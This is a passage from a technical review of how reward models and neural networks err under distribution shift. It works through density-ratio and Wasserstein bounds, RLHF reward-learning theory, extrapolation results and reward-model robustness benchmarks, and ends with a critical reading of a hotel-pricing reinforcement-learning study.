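Shen and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the best f in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, and adjust the features to reduce the estimate of W₁. They tested this on 12 tasks in which a classifier learned from reviews of one type of product and judged reviews of another. Average accuracy was 82.4 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for a classifier trained without adaptation. The estimate is less suitable for a guarantee, because a network that does not find the best f can underestimate W₁. Adjusting the features can also cause feature collapse, which reduces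 W₁ but can make L_r or λ larger.

### The density-ratio bound

Tang and colleagues bound the error without using any distance between inputs. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times likelier x is under the test distribution than under the training distribution. Averaging any function over the test distribution is the same as multiplying it by w and averaging over the training distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Therefore

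average test error = E_train[w · |e|] ≤ √E_train[w²] · √E_train[e²].

The average of w over the training distribution is 1, so the average of w² is 1 plus the average of (w − 1)². That last average is called the χ² divergence, and the bound becomes

average test error ≤ √(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square training error).

Tang and colleagues apply this limit to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a policy trains against a reward model fitted to human preferences. They consider the average of m − r over the policy's responses, which they call the reward-shift error. It can't be larger than the average absolute error, so the same limit holds.

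Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's training prompts are about maths, and the share rises to 40 percent in use. If nothing else changes, w is 4 for maths prompts and 2/3 for the others. The average of w² is 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 2, so the factor is √2. The error in use is therefore at most 41 percent higher than the training error, no matter how different maths prompts are from the rest or how abruptly the reward changes between them.

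The policy can have a much larger effect. Tang and colleagues show that the factor is at most the product of a factor for the prompts and a factor for the policy, with the policy factor taken at the worst-case prompt. For example, a response might consist of 500 choices between two words, where the old policy picks each word half the time and the new one picks one of the two 57 percent of the time. The average of w² is then 1.0196 for one choice and 1.0196⁵⁰⁰, or about 16,400, for the whole response. The factor is the square root of this, about 128, so a root-mean-square training error of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.28, which is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

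This factor is also easy to underestimate. Averaging w over the new policy's responses gives the same 16,400 in theory, but a typical response has a ratio of only about 140. Rare responses account for most of the average, and a small sample will probably miss them.

A few entirely new inputs needn't make the bound useless. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure overlap with the E_M-divergence, the total amount by which the test probability exceeds M times the training probability. Splitting the test distribution at that threshold gives

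average test error ≤ M · (average training error) + R_max · E_M.

If 1 percent of test inputs never occur in training and the others follow the training distribution, the χ² bound is infinite. With M = 1, the split version is the average training error plus 0.01 R_max.

Wang and Mao derive a bound from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of w over the test distribution. Their bound adds a term to the training error instead of multiplying that error by a factor. If errors are at most 1 and the test distribution covers half the training region evenly, as in the first case below, the added term is 0.59. A model with no training error would then have a bound of 0.59, while the χ² bound would be zero.

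### Two test distributions

Both bounds apply to the earlier example, with true reward r(x) = x², reward model m(x) = x − 1/8 and training inputs uniform on [0, 1]. The average absolute training error is 0.076 and the root-mean-square training error is 0.085.

If the test inputs are uniform on [0, ½], w is 2 on that interval and 0 elsewhere, so the average of w² is 2 and the factor is √2. The optimal transport plan sends x to x/2, which moves the inputs by 0.25 on average, so W₁ is 0.25. If the test inputs are uniform on [1, 1.5], they can't occur in training, so w is infinite. The optimal plan sends x to 1 + x/2, and W₁ is 0.75. L_e is 1 over [0, 1] and 2 over [0, 1.5].

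| | Test inputs on [0, ½] | Test inputs on [1, 1.5] |
|---|---|---|
| √(1 + χ²) | 1.41 | infinite |
| W₁ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Density-ratio bound | 0.12 | infinite |
| Wasserstein bound | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Actual average error | 0.076 | 0.46 |

The density-ratio bound is better when the test inputs already appear in the training distribution and only their frequencies change. It needs no feature map or Lipschitz constant, and r can have any number of jumps. But the training distribution must cover all the test inputs, and even a tiny shift can violate that condition. If a hotel has only ever charged $200 and switches to $199, the density ratio is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is $1. The Wasserstein bound is better for new inputs that lie close to old ones, provided that the distance is meaningful and the Lipschitz constant L_e remains valid out to the test inputs.

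The two bounds can be combined. The density ratio bounds the error on an intermediate distribution inside the training region, and W₁ bounds the increase in error from there to the test distribution. For the test inputs on [1, 1.5], a good choice of intermediate distribution is the uniform distribution on [0.88, 1]. Its density-ratio factor is 2.89, which limits its average error to 0.25. The average distance from there to the test inputs is 0.31, which adds 0.62 to the bound. The total is 0.87, a little over half of the bound from W₁ alone.

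If ε is known, the pointwise bound is tighter still. The test inputs on [1, 1.5] are on average 0.25 from the training region, so their average error is at most 0.125 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.625.

### From preference error to reward error

These bounds start from an error in the reward, but comparisons only measure how well a model predicts preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one reply to another is σ(t), where t is the first reply's reward minus the second's. The slope of σ is e^t/(1 + e^t)², which is ¼ at t = 0 but only 0.0066 at t = 5. If the true gap and the predicted gap are both between −5 and 5, the error in the gap can be up to 1/0.0066, or about 150, times the error in the probability.

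For example, when one reply is better by 5, raters choose it in 99.33 percent of comparisons. A model that predicts 99.23 percent has a gap of 4.86, so an error of 0.001 in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.14 in the reward gap. Between two equally good replies, the same error in probability corresponds to an error of only 0.004 in the gap. If nothing limits the predicted gap, no constant factor bounds the error in the gap in terms of the error in probability. A model that predicts a gap of 20 instead of 5 is off by 15, but its predicted probability is off by less than 0.007.

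The opposite conversion is easy. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that a small squared error in the reward guarantees a small error in predicted preferences, because the slope of σ is never more than ¼.

Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error in preference probability is 0.01 and all reward gaps are at most 5. The root-mean-square error in the gaps may then be as high as 1.5. If the same policy wrote both replies independently, and we subtract each function's average for the prompt, the error for a single reply is smaller by a factor of √2, so it is at most about 1.06. With the shift towards maths prompts, the density-ratio factor of √2 raises this bound back to 1.5, which is almost a third of the largest gap allowed.

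Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists when people supply only comparisons. Doubling all of a model's scores leaves every ranking unchanged, so a model can rank all replies correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error. They measure success by how often a policy's replies beat those of a reference policy. This measure fits comparison data better, but they prove that a small ranking error doesn't guarantee a small loss in average true reward. The hotel cares about dollars, so it would still need to know the numerical error.

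### How much comparison data it takes

Recent estimation bounds contain the same factor of 150. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error in a reward model's parameters. The bound shrinks to zero roughly like √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons. An earlier bound for nonlinear models included an error term that does not vanish as n grows.

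For a linear reward, their result limits the root-mean-square error in the predicted gaps. With 12 parameters and 61,619 comparisons, the limit at 95 percent confidence is 0.09 if all gaps are close to zero and about 3.5 if gaps can reach 5. The calculation uses the flattest part of σ that any pair in the data could reach, so one pair with a very large gap can loosen the limit for the entire dataset.

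Chen and colleagues also assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, and that the comparisons give information about every direction in which the parameters could change. Each comparison gives information about only one direction, so the second assumption requires at least as many comparisons as trained parameters. Fine-tuning all of a large language model's weights on 80,000 comparisons doesn't meet this requirement.

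*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the average squared error of the reward itself, for networks whose size grows with the data, without assuming that the network can represent the true reward exactly. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks like N^(−β/(d+2β)), where N is the number of comparisons, d is now the number of input features and β measures how smooth the true reward is. For a reward with bounded slopes and no further smoothness, β is 1. With twelve features, the exponent is then −1/14, and ten million comparisons reduce this term only to 0.32. The term is also multiplied by constants that include the factor of up to 150.

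Their theorem covers a fixed, finite set of actions and requires enough comparisons between them. If raters never compare the replies in one group with those in another, the data can't determine how much better one group is than the other. This condition is hard to meet for chatbots, which can give a practically unlimited number of replies.

Both bounds limit the error only on the distribution that the comparisons came from. To bound the error on test inputs from a different distribution, a developer would still have to apply a density-ratio factor or a Wasserstein term.

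### Importance-weighted reward models

Density ratios can also improve the reward model itself. When a model can't fit the true reward everywhere, weighting the training examples by w favors accuracy on the test inputs. In the running example, the straight line with the smallest squared error on [0, 1] is x − 1/6, and its root-mean-square error on [0, ½] is 0.075. Giving the examples on [0, ½] a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0 changes the line to x/2 − 1/24 and reduces that error to 0.019. This weighting isn't possible for test inputs on [1, 1.5], because there are no training examples there.

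Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to language models. They train a policy for a while, retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights, and repeat. Each comparison's weight is the product of its two replies' density ratios. These ratios come from the probabilities that both policies assign to each reply, so the reweighting needs no new replies or ratings.

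With enough data, the weighted reward model's preference loss under the current policy provably approaches the lowest loss achievable by any model of its type. The bound on the remaining gap is proportional to the largest weight and, for typical model classes, to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. If each reply can be up to 10 times likelier under the current policy, a comparison of two replies can have a weight of 100, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as much data. Converting this bound on preference loss into one on reward error adds a factor of up to 150.

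Ackermann and colleagues trained small language models to summarise online posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. To avoid extreme weights, they raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time with standard reinforcement learning and 73.6 percent of the time with two rounds of reweighting.

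Much of the gain may come from also changing the penalty for drift. Standard training penalises a policy for drifting from the original model, while the new method penalises drift from the policy at the start of the current round. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training won 59.6 percent of the time. Updating only the model that drift is measured from raised the win rate to 67.5 percent. Also retraining the reward model with weights raised it to 68.6 percent after one round of reweighting and 71.7 percent after two.

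## How neural networks behave outside their training data

A neural network can fit every training example and still give any output on a new input, so training error alone gives no provable bound on its error elsewhere. But several theorems describe how networks trained in the ordinary way behave outside their training data.

### A spike made of three units

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. In the running example, the true reward is r(x) = x², the training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the reward model is m(x) = x − 1/8. Now add three ReLU units to the model:

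s(x) = (A/h) · [max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 1 − h) + max(0, x − 1 − 2h)].

All three units are off at every training input, so s is zero there. Past 1, the first unit makes s rise with a slope of A/h until it reaches a height of A at 1 + h. The second turns the rise into an equally steep fall, and the third stops the fall at zero. With A = 100 and h = 0.01, adding s raises the model's output at 1.01 from 0.885 to 100.885, while the true reward there is about 1.02. The largest training error, ε, is still 0.125.

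Since A can be any number, the training error alone can't bound the error at 1.01. More data from the same interval wouldn't help. Clipping the output to the range of possible rewards limits the error to the size of that range, which is a vacuous bound.

The construction also works with thousands of features. If a test vector lies outside the convex hull of the training vectors (the set of all their weighted averages), it lies farther than all of them along some direction. Adding a spike along that direction changes the test score without changing any training score.

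Even so, the network with the spike has a Lipschitz constant of 10,001, its steepest slope. The three-term bound at 1.01 is then about 100.16, just above the actual error of about 99.86. But no single constant holds for every network with the same training error, and for a large transformer, the upper limits researchers can compute for this constant are far too high to be useful.

A known limit on L_m rules out the spike. If the whole model can't be steeper than 5, the three units can add a slope of at most 4, so any spike they make is at most 0.04 high at 1.01. But the same spike could be in the true reward instead, and a limit on L_m wouldn't rule that out.

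*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives a smoother example. Between −π and π, the function sin x and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. At 2π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. Giving the network sin x and cos x as features instead of x removes the problem, because every new input then has the same features as some input between −π and π. But this works only if the true function repeats, which we can't confirm from the data. The paper calls guaranteed extrapolation in deep learning an unsolved problem. The general theory of distribution shift is little help here, because its bounds usually require test inputs to overlap with training inputs, as *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) points out.

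### Straight lines beyond the data

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights in many small steps that lower the training error. Many different networks can fit the same data, and gradient descent is more likely to produce some of them than others. This bias leads to implicit generalisation, which is behaviour on new inputs that results from the architecture and training rather than from an enforced constraint.

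Theorists understand this best in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights on a suitable scale and learns in infinitely small steps. Training then amounts to kernel regression. Averaged over the random starting weights, the prediction at a new input x is

k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the training labels, K holds a similarity score for every pair of training inputs, and k(x) holds the similarities between x and each training input. The architecture fixes how to compute similarity. Together with the data, it therefore determines the average prediction everywhere, which leaves no room for an arbitrary spike.

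Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained in this regime with squared error becomes linear along every ray from the origin. At distance t along a ray, the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks like 1/t. The network becomes linear because each unit's output becomes proportional to t as t grows. At the point tv on the ray in direction v, a unit with weights a and constant b outputs max(0, t a·v + b), which equals t · max(0, a·v + b/t), and b/t approaches zero.

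In trained finite networks of various depths and widths, the outputs along each ray became almost perfectly linear almost immediately past the training data. Straight lines fitted to the outputs in this region always had an R² above 0.99.

The theorem describes the shape of the predictions but doesn't bound their error. In the running example, suppose a network fits x² on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as possible with eight linear pieces of equal width. Its largest training error is 1/512, far below the single line's 1/8. If the network extends its last piece past x = 1, it predicts about 1.94 at x = 1.5, where the true reward is 2.25. More pieces bring the last slope closer to 2, but the error never drops below 0.25 at x = 1.5 or below 4 at x = 3.

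Trained networks don't reach the best possible fit even within the range of their training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small ReLU networks to x² and found errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times the minimum possible with the same number of linear pieces.

A straight line is correct if the true reward is linear, but the network also has to find the right line. Xu and colleagues prove that it will, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, networks extrapolated badly when one input was constant or when some inputs were always positive. Hotel prices and days until arrival are never negative, so the raw data would fail this condition. Subtracting the averages would fix that, but it wouldn't help if the hotel had never changed its price.

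### Other architectures

*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends the straight-line result to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. It also shows that the outputs of networks that multiply their layers' outputs together follow polynomials outside the training data. Self-attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the input, so there is little reason to expect a transformer's outputs to follow straight lines there.

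One of their theorems can't be right as stated. According to the theorem, a network of this kind learns any quadratic function exactly from a training set that contains one unit vector along each axis and its negative. With two inputs, x₁x₂ and the function that is zero everywhere both equal zero at all four of those points, so the labels don't determine which of the two the network should learn.

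The details of how a network extrapolates depend on more than its architecture. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that ReLU networks extrapolate quadratically at test points close to the origin. Many current networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function. Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network whose output grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

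Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, has a much larger effect. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that without it, some training sets make an infinitely wide ReLU network's average prediction grow without limit. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the average prediction stays bounded for every input, however distant.

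With normalisation, no similarity score is larger than some constant C. If there are n labels, none larger than y_max in absolute value, then k(x) has a length of at most C√n and y has a length of at most y_max√n. Multiplying by K⁻¹ stretches a vector by at most 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, so the prediction is at most n · C · y_max/λ. (The published formula puts the label size under a square root, which can't be right in general, because multiplying every label by 100 multiplies the predictions by 100 but that bound by only 10.) Since λ is never larger than C, the bound is at least n · y_max. For 80,000 labels between 0 and 1, the bound is at least 80,000, and clipping the output guarantees a much lower one.

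A bounded prediction can be less accurate than an unbounded one. In experiments by Ziomek and colleagues, the predictions of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off outside the data, while those of networks without it continued the local trend. If a reward model for x² levelled off at x = 1, it would be wrong by 1.25 at x = 1.5, while a line continuing from x = 1 with the correct slope would be wrong by 0.25. If the true reward also levelled off, the line would be less accurate.

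Ziomek and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on training, because some weights that minimise the training error still produce arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation.

### Networks with the smallest weights

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, proves a bound on the error itself for one class of networks. These networks have one input, one output and one hidden layer of ReLU units, plus a linear term. Many such networks fit every label exactly, and Hanin studies the ones among these with the smallest sum of squared weights in the ReLU units.

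Earlier work showed that keeping these weights small is equivalent to keeping the total change in slope small. Fitting ten labels of x² at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 requires a total change in slope of 1.6, because the slope rises from 0.3 between the first two labels to 1.9 between the last two. The spike with A = 100 and h = 0.01 would add 40,000 to this total, because the slope rises by 10,000, falls by 20,000 and rises by 10,000 again.

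Hanin proves that a network of this class is never steeper than the steepest line between two neighbouring labels. If the labels are exact and come from a reward with Lipschitz constant L_r, then the network's constant L_m is at most L_r. This requires no constraint on the network except small weights. With n labels at 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1, the error is at most 2L_r/n anywhere between 0 and 1. This is the three-term bound with ε = 0, L_m ≤ L_r and δ = 1/n.

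Beyond the last labeled point, the network continues the line through the last two labeled points. In the example, it predicts 1.95 at 1.5, an error of 0.3. The limit on L_m still holds there, but a guarantee also requires a value of L_r that is valid at the test point. Hanin calls it plausible that gradient descent finds these networks but doesn't prove it.

None of these theorems covers a reward model built from a language model. Its width is finite, its features usually change during training, it has attention layers, and it learns from comparisons. Rays from the origin also have no counterpart in text, because in a typical vocabulary no word's vector is exactly ten times another's. As a function of its last layer's features φ, the model is w · φ + b, which is linear everywhere. Training can recover the reward outside the data if the reward is also linear in those features, but nothing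 guarantees that it is.

### A theorem about reward models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, come closer. They compare two kinds of reward model that developers can build from the same language model and the same comparisons. An explicit reward model adds a linear output layer to the network's features. An implicit one takes the reward to be

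β · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the language model's probability for response y after training, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a positive constant.

The theorem assumes that the features stay fixed, that each response is a single token (a word or part of one), and that both models can rank all the training pairs correctly. Under these conditions, the implicit model learns nothing about tokens that don't occur in the training pairs. A language model has one output vector for each token, and the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities depends only on their two vectors and the prompt's features. Training on a pair therefore changes only the vectors of the two tokens in it. Two unseen tokens keep their old vectors, so their rewards stay tied throughout training, which counts as an accuracy of 50 percent.

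The explicit model does better if its features are good. Its weight vector gradually turns towards the direction that separates the better training responses from the worse ones by the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The theorem doesn't give the number of such pairs, which depends on the features and has to be measured.

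The result concerns rankings, not the size of the rewards. The training loss approaches zero only if the predicted reward gaps between better and worse responses grow without limit. With fixed features, this requires the weight vector to grow without limit too, and its length is the Lipschitz constant L_m. The Lipschitz bound on the error therefore grows without limit, even if the ranking stays perfect.

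Razin and colleagues then tested models without these restrictions. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2 percent of the time. The implicit models did much worse than guessing because training had raised the rewards of the original words but moved the rewards of their paraphrases in the wrong direction.

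A larger experiment used six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on pairs of responses.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
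| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models handled new wording better, but implicit models trained on chat did better on maths and code. When trained on maths, the two kinds did equally well on familiar data, so a developer who tested them only on that data would have had no warning that one would drop to chance on another maths benchmark.

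### Rewording and translation

An early study found that changing the responses reduced a reward model's accuracy more than changing the prompts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated English texts (the prompts) and their summaries (the responses) into French, Spanish and German. The reward model ranked 72.3 percent of the original pairs correctly, 70.3 percent with translated prompts, 65.7 percent with translated summaries and 64.4 percent with both. One likely reason for the smaller drop with translated prompts is that both summaries in a pair share a prompt, so any error that the prompt adds to both scores cancels in the comparison.

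They also replaced, inserted or deleted random words to increase the shift gradually. Small changes to the responses lowered the model's accuracy faster than its confidence. Heavy changes lowered its confidence too, and the model became better calibrated than on the original data. So its confidence was least trustworthy fairly close to the training data, where δ is small.

For *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench and tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models. The transformations include paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and shortened variable names in code. Nearly all of them should leave the correct ranking unchanged, so most of the added mistakes come from m. Accuracy fell for every type of model, sometimes below chance. Seven of the models output a score directly, and the most accurate of these lost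 first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

In the benchmark's maths problems, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading, so a model can pick the correct solution by its format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95 percent to as low as 73 percent. The model's correct choice had depended on the format for at least a fifth of the problems.

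They also trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it. Like a penalty on steep gradients, this penalty gives no guarantee beyond the sampled inputs, but it helped with transformations that weren't in the training data. On chat, accuracy on transformed inputs rose from 78.3 to 82.6 percent, though accuracy on the original inputs fell from 93.6 to 90.5 percent. On reasoning problems, the drop in accuracy from all transformations together shrank from 20.7 to 15.8 points, but the drop from paraphrases alone grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points.

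A model's stability on one task may not carry over to another. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests language models that grade other models' answers, using several wordings of the grading instructions. The order of the graded models changed in 43.3 percent of comparisons between two wordings on a test of factual correctness, but never changed on a test of dialogue.

### New prompts, tasks and policies

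*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on prompts that are mostly new and written by people. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and the best reached 84.1 percent. The new prompts don't explain the whole drop, because the format also changed: a model must pick the best of four responses instead of two. If a model scores the best response above each alternative 95 percent of the time, independently, it scores it above all three only 86 percent of the time.

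*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. Zhou and Li wrote four responses in different styles to the same task, and for each response they wrote a prompt that makes it the right choice. The best accuracy among 24 reward models was 69.97 percent when the model chose between two responses and 49.27 percent when it chose among four.

The type of shift can matter more than the variety of the training data. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts whether an AI agent will complete a task. On runs by an agent absent from its training data, the model scored 0.795 after training on one other agent and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 for familiar agents. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it did no better than an untrained network, however many agents or benchmarks the training data included. A policy that improves at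 familiar tasks may therefore cause a milder shift than a new kind of task does, although none of these agents had trained against the reward model.

### Average accuracy and worst cases

A good result on one of these tests is evidence about more inputs of the same kind, but it can't rule out a spike elsewhere. The transformations that researchers choose in advance also aren't the worst ones. Wu and colleagues designed theirs without reference to any particular model, and they expect that transformations aimed at one model would degrade its performance more. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a stricter standard. It counts a model as unstable on a pair if even one change that preserves the meaning reverses a correct ranking, so a model can pass thousands of random paraphrases and still be unstable.

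When a reward model gives different scores to two equally good responses, at least one score must be wrong, but equal scores don't prove that either is right. Accuracy may not reveal these errors, because the ranking stays correct when the better response in a pair gets too high a score. In *reWordBench*, some transformations changed the scores drastically but hardly changed accuracy.

Rare errors also matter more when responses are selected for high scores. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one response in 1,000 and ranks all others correctly. In a test with 3,000 pairs, about three of the worse responses would be overrated, so the measured accuracy would be about 99.9 percent. But if a developer samples 512 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the sample has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one overrated response, which will probably have the highest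 score.

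## A test in hotel pricing with a choice model

Shen and Jaillet use the Lipschitz bound to argue that a reward model with a simple, known formula should cope better with new conditions than a neural network. They tested this in a simulated hotel by comparing a pricing method that uses such a model with one that doesn't.

### Filling in revenue that arrives late

The hotel has 26 rooms and 13 possible prices between $450 and $800. A booking brings in some revenue immediately, but the customer may change or cancel it over the next 1 to 14 days. According to Shen and Jaillet, these later changes make up 20 to 40 percent of total revenue, so a price that looks good at booking may turn out badly within two weeks.

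Both methods use Q-learning. For each state s and price a, it estimates Q(s, a), the total revenue the hotel can expect if it charges a now and prices as well as possible afterwards. The state is just the number of rooms left. After each decision, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for this decision and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, gives later revenue slightly less weight. A neural network with about 22,000 parameters computes the Q-values.

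The target includes r, part of which the hotel doesn't know yet. The baseline method keeps each decision in a buffer until the delayed revenue arrives, then learns from it. The choice-assisted method instead draws an outcome for each new booking (keep, modify, cancel or no-show) from a multinomial logit model, adds the corresponding revenue to what the hotel has already received, and learns from the total immediately. Shen and Jaillet fitted the model's 47 parameters to 61,619 real bookings and then held them fixed.

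The simulator's customers follow the same fitted logit model, except in tests that deliberately change their behaviour. Shen and Jaillet acknowledge that this setting favours their method and that a simulation cannot replace a trial in a real hotel.

### Proposition 30

The theoretical argument is Proposition 30 in their supplement. Its first part is the three-term bound, ε + (L_m + L_r)δ, applied to the choice model. According to the second part, a learner with no explicit structure, such as the baseline's network, can be wrong by as much as R_max, the largest possible reward, on any input outside the training support. The choice model therefore has the lower worst-case error if

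δ < (R_max − ε)/(L_m + L_r).

This is the same condition that makes the choice model's bound informative.

The proof doesn't assume that real customers follow a logit model. If they don't, the model fits them less well and ε is larger, but the bound still holds.

For the logit model, L_m = B · R_max, where B is an upper bound on the length of the weight vectors. The condition then requires δ to be below 1/B, even if ε and L_r are both zero. Shen and Jaillet state that demand shifts of 30 percent correspond to a δ of about 0.3, so B would have to be below 3.3.

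But L_r is zero only if the true reward is the same for every input. In the simulator without a shift, the true reward is the choice model, so L_r equals L_m. Using B · R_max for both L_r and L_m lowers the limit on B to about 1.7. Centring the rewards halves both constants and raises the limit back to 3.3.

Shen and Jaillet report neither B nor L_r. They kept every coefficient between −10 and 10 during fitting, so the vector of twelve coefficients can be as long as 34.6. With B = 34.6, the formula gives a vacuous bound once δ reaches 0.029. The choice probabilities on their data stayed between 0.02 and 0.85, which suggests that the coefficients are much smaller than the limits allow. This range doesn't determine B, however, because B also depends on how Shen and Jaillet scaled the features, which they don't explain.

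They also don't derive the 0.3 figure, and they tested demand shifts of 15 and 50 percent, not 30. If δ is proportional to the shift, then δ is 0.5 for a 50 percent shift and B must be below 2, again with L_r at zero.

The value of ε is missing too. Shen and Jaillet report an average validation error of $2.30, which is less than 2 percent of the average booking revenue and about 12 percent of the delayed part. Since this is an average, ε could be far larger. Elsewhere they put the model's error at about 0.004, which is 1/√61,619. This figure reflects how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it omits the constant and doesn't bound the largest error.

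### Results with and without a shift

Without a shift, the two methods performed about equally well. Shen and Jaillet trained each one from 20 random starting points and compared them at seven stages, from 10 to 140 episodes of training. The choice-assisted method's revenue ranged from 4.2 percent lower to 3.4 percent higher than the other method's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, an equivalence test couldn't confirm that the methods were within 5 percent of each other.

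They also tried planning with the choice model directly, by simulating the next 24 hours for each price and picking the best one. This earned about $9,000, compared with about $11,700 for the two learning methods. The planner's model matched the simulator, but the planner looked only a day ahead.

For the shift tests, they trained both methods under the original conditions and evaluated them under eight altered ones, with 54 runs per method in each. To create each altered condition, they multiplied either the demand intercept or the sensitivity to competitors' prices by a fixed factor.

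| Change | Baseline | Choice-assisted | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand −50% | −$1,803 | −$1,598 | +11.4% |
| Demand −15% | $6,029 | $6,780 | +12.4% |
| Demand +15% | $13,415 | $12,894 | −3.9% |
| Demand +50% | $24,649 | $26,547 | +7.7% |
| Competition −30% | $12,189 | $13,457 | +10.4% |
| Competition −15% | $11,234 | $11,892 | +5.9% |
| Competition +15% | $10,917 | $9,866 | −9.6% |
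| Competition +30% | $9,906 | $9,719 | −1.9% |

Shen and Jaillet count five gains, two losses and one difference too small to be significant. When they halved the demand intercept, both methods lost money, so the 11.4 percent gain means only that the choice-assisted method lost less. Oddly, that method did better when demand fell or rose by half but worse when it rose slightly. Shen and Jaillet leave the explanation to future work.

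Shen and Jaillet state in their abstract that five gains remain significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, but the p-values in their table allow at most four. The correction requires smaller p-values when researchers run many tests. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good.) Shen and Jaillet count ten tests, because the unshifted case appears twice. For five gains to remain significant, the fifth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.0083, but only four of the ten are below 0.01. Neither loss remains significant. A figure caption in the supplement also gives four significant gains.

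The effect sizes raise a more serious doubt. The largest reported for a significant difference is 0.52 standard deviations. With 54 runs per method, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, while the correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.005. If the effect sizes are right, none of the gains is significant after the correction. But the table also lists p-values below 0.001 for three gains, so the effect sizes and the p-values can't both be right. The discrepancy is hard to resolve because the paper also gives two different learning rates and several totals for the number of runs.

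### Customers who don't follow the model

Shen and Jaillet also tested what happens when the logit model has the wrong form. In one test, customers disliked prices far from the average, and their dislike grew with the square of the distance. The fitted model has no term for this. Even the mildest version of the effect cut the odds of a booking by a factor of 4.6 at a price $175 from the average.

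| Strength of the squared term | Baseline | Choice-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,330 | $10,657 |
| Mild | $402 | −$36 |
| Moderate | −$1,445 | −$1,707 |
| Severe | −$2,787 | −$2,969 |

Most of the damage must have a cause other than the choice model's errors, because the baseline also collapsed and it learns only from actual revenue. Shen and Jaillet conclude that these errors mislead Q-learning, which may explain part of the result. But if the errors caused the remaining gap, we would expect it to widen as the choice model became less accurate, and it narrowed from $438 to $262 to $182.

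The logit model also assumes that the relative probabilities of two options don't depend on the other options. The documentation for Stata, a statistics program, calls this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose half of all customers book a standard room, a quarter book a deluxe room and a quarter book nothing. If the deluxe rooms sell out, the logit model keeps the ratio of standard bookings to non-bookings at 2 to 1, so it predicts that a third of customers will book nothing. But nearly everyone who wanted a deluxe room might take a standard one instead.

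Shen and Jaillet built three simulators outside the logit family:
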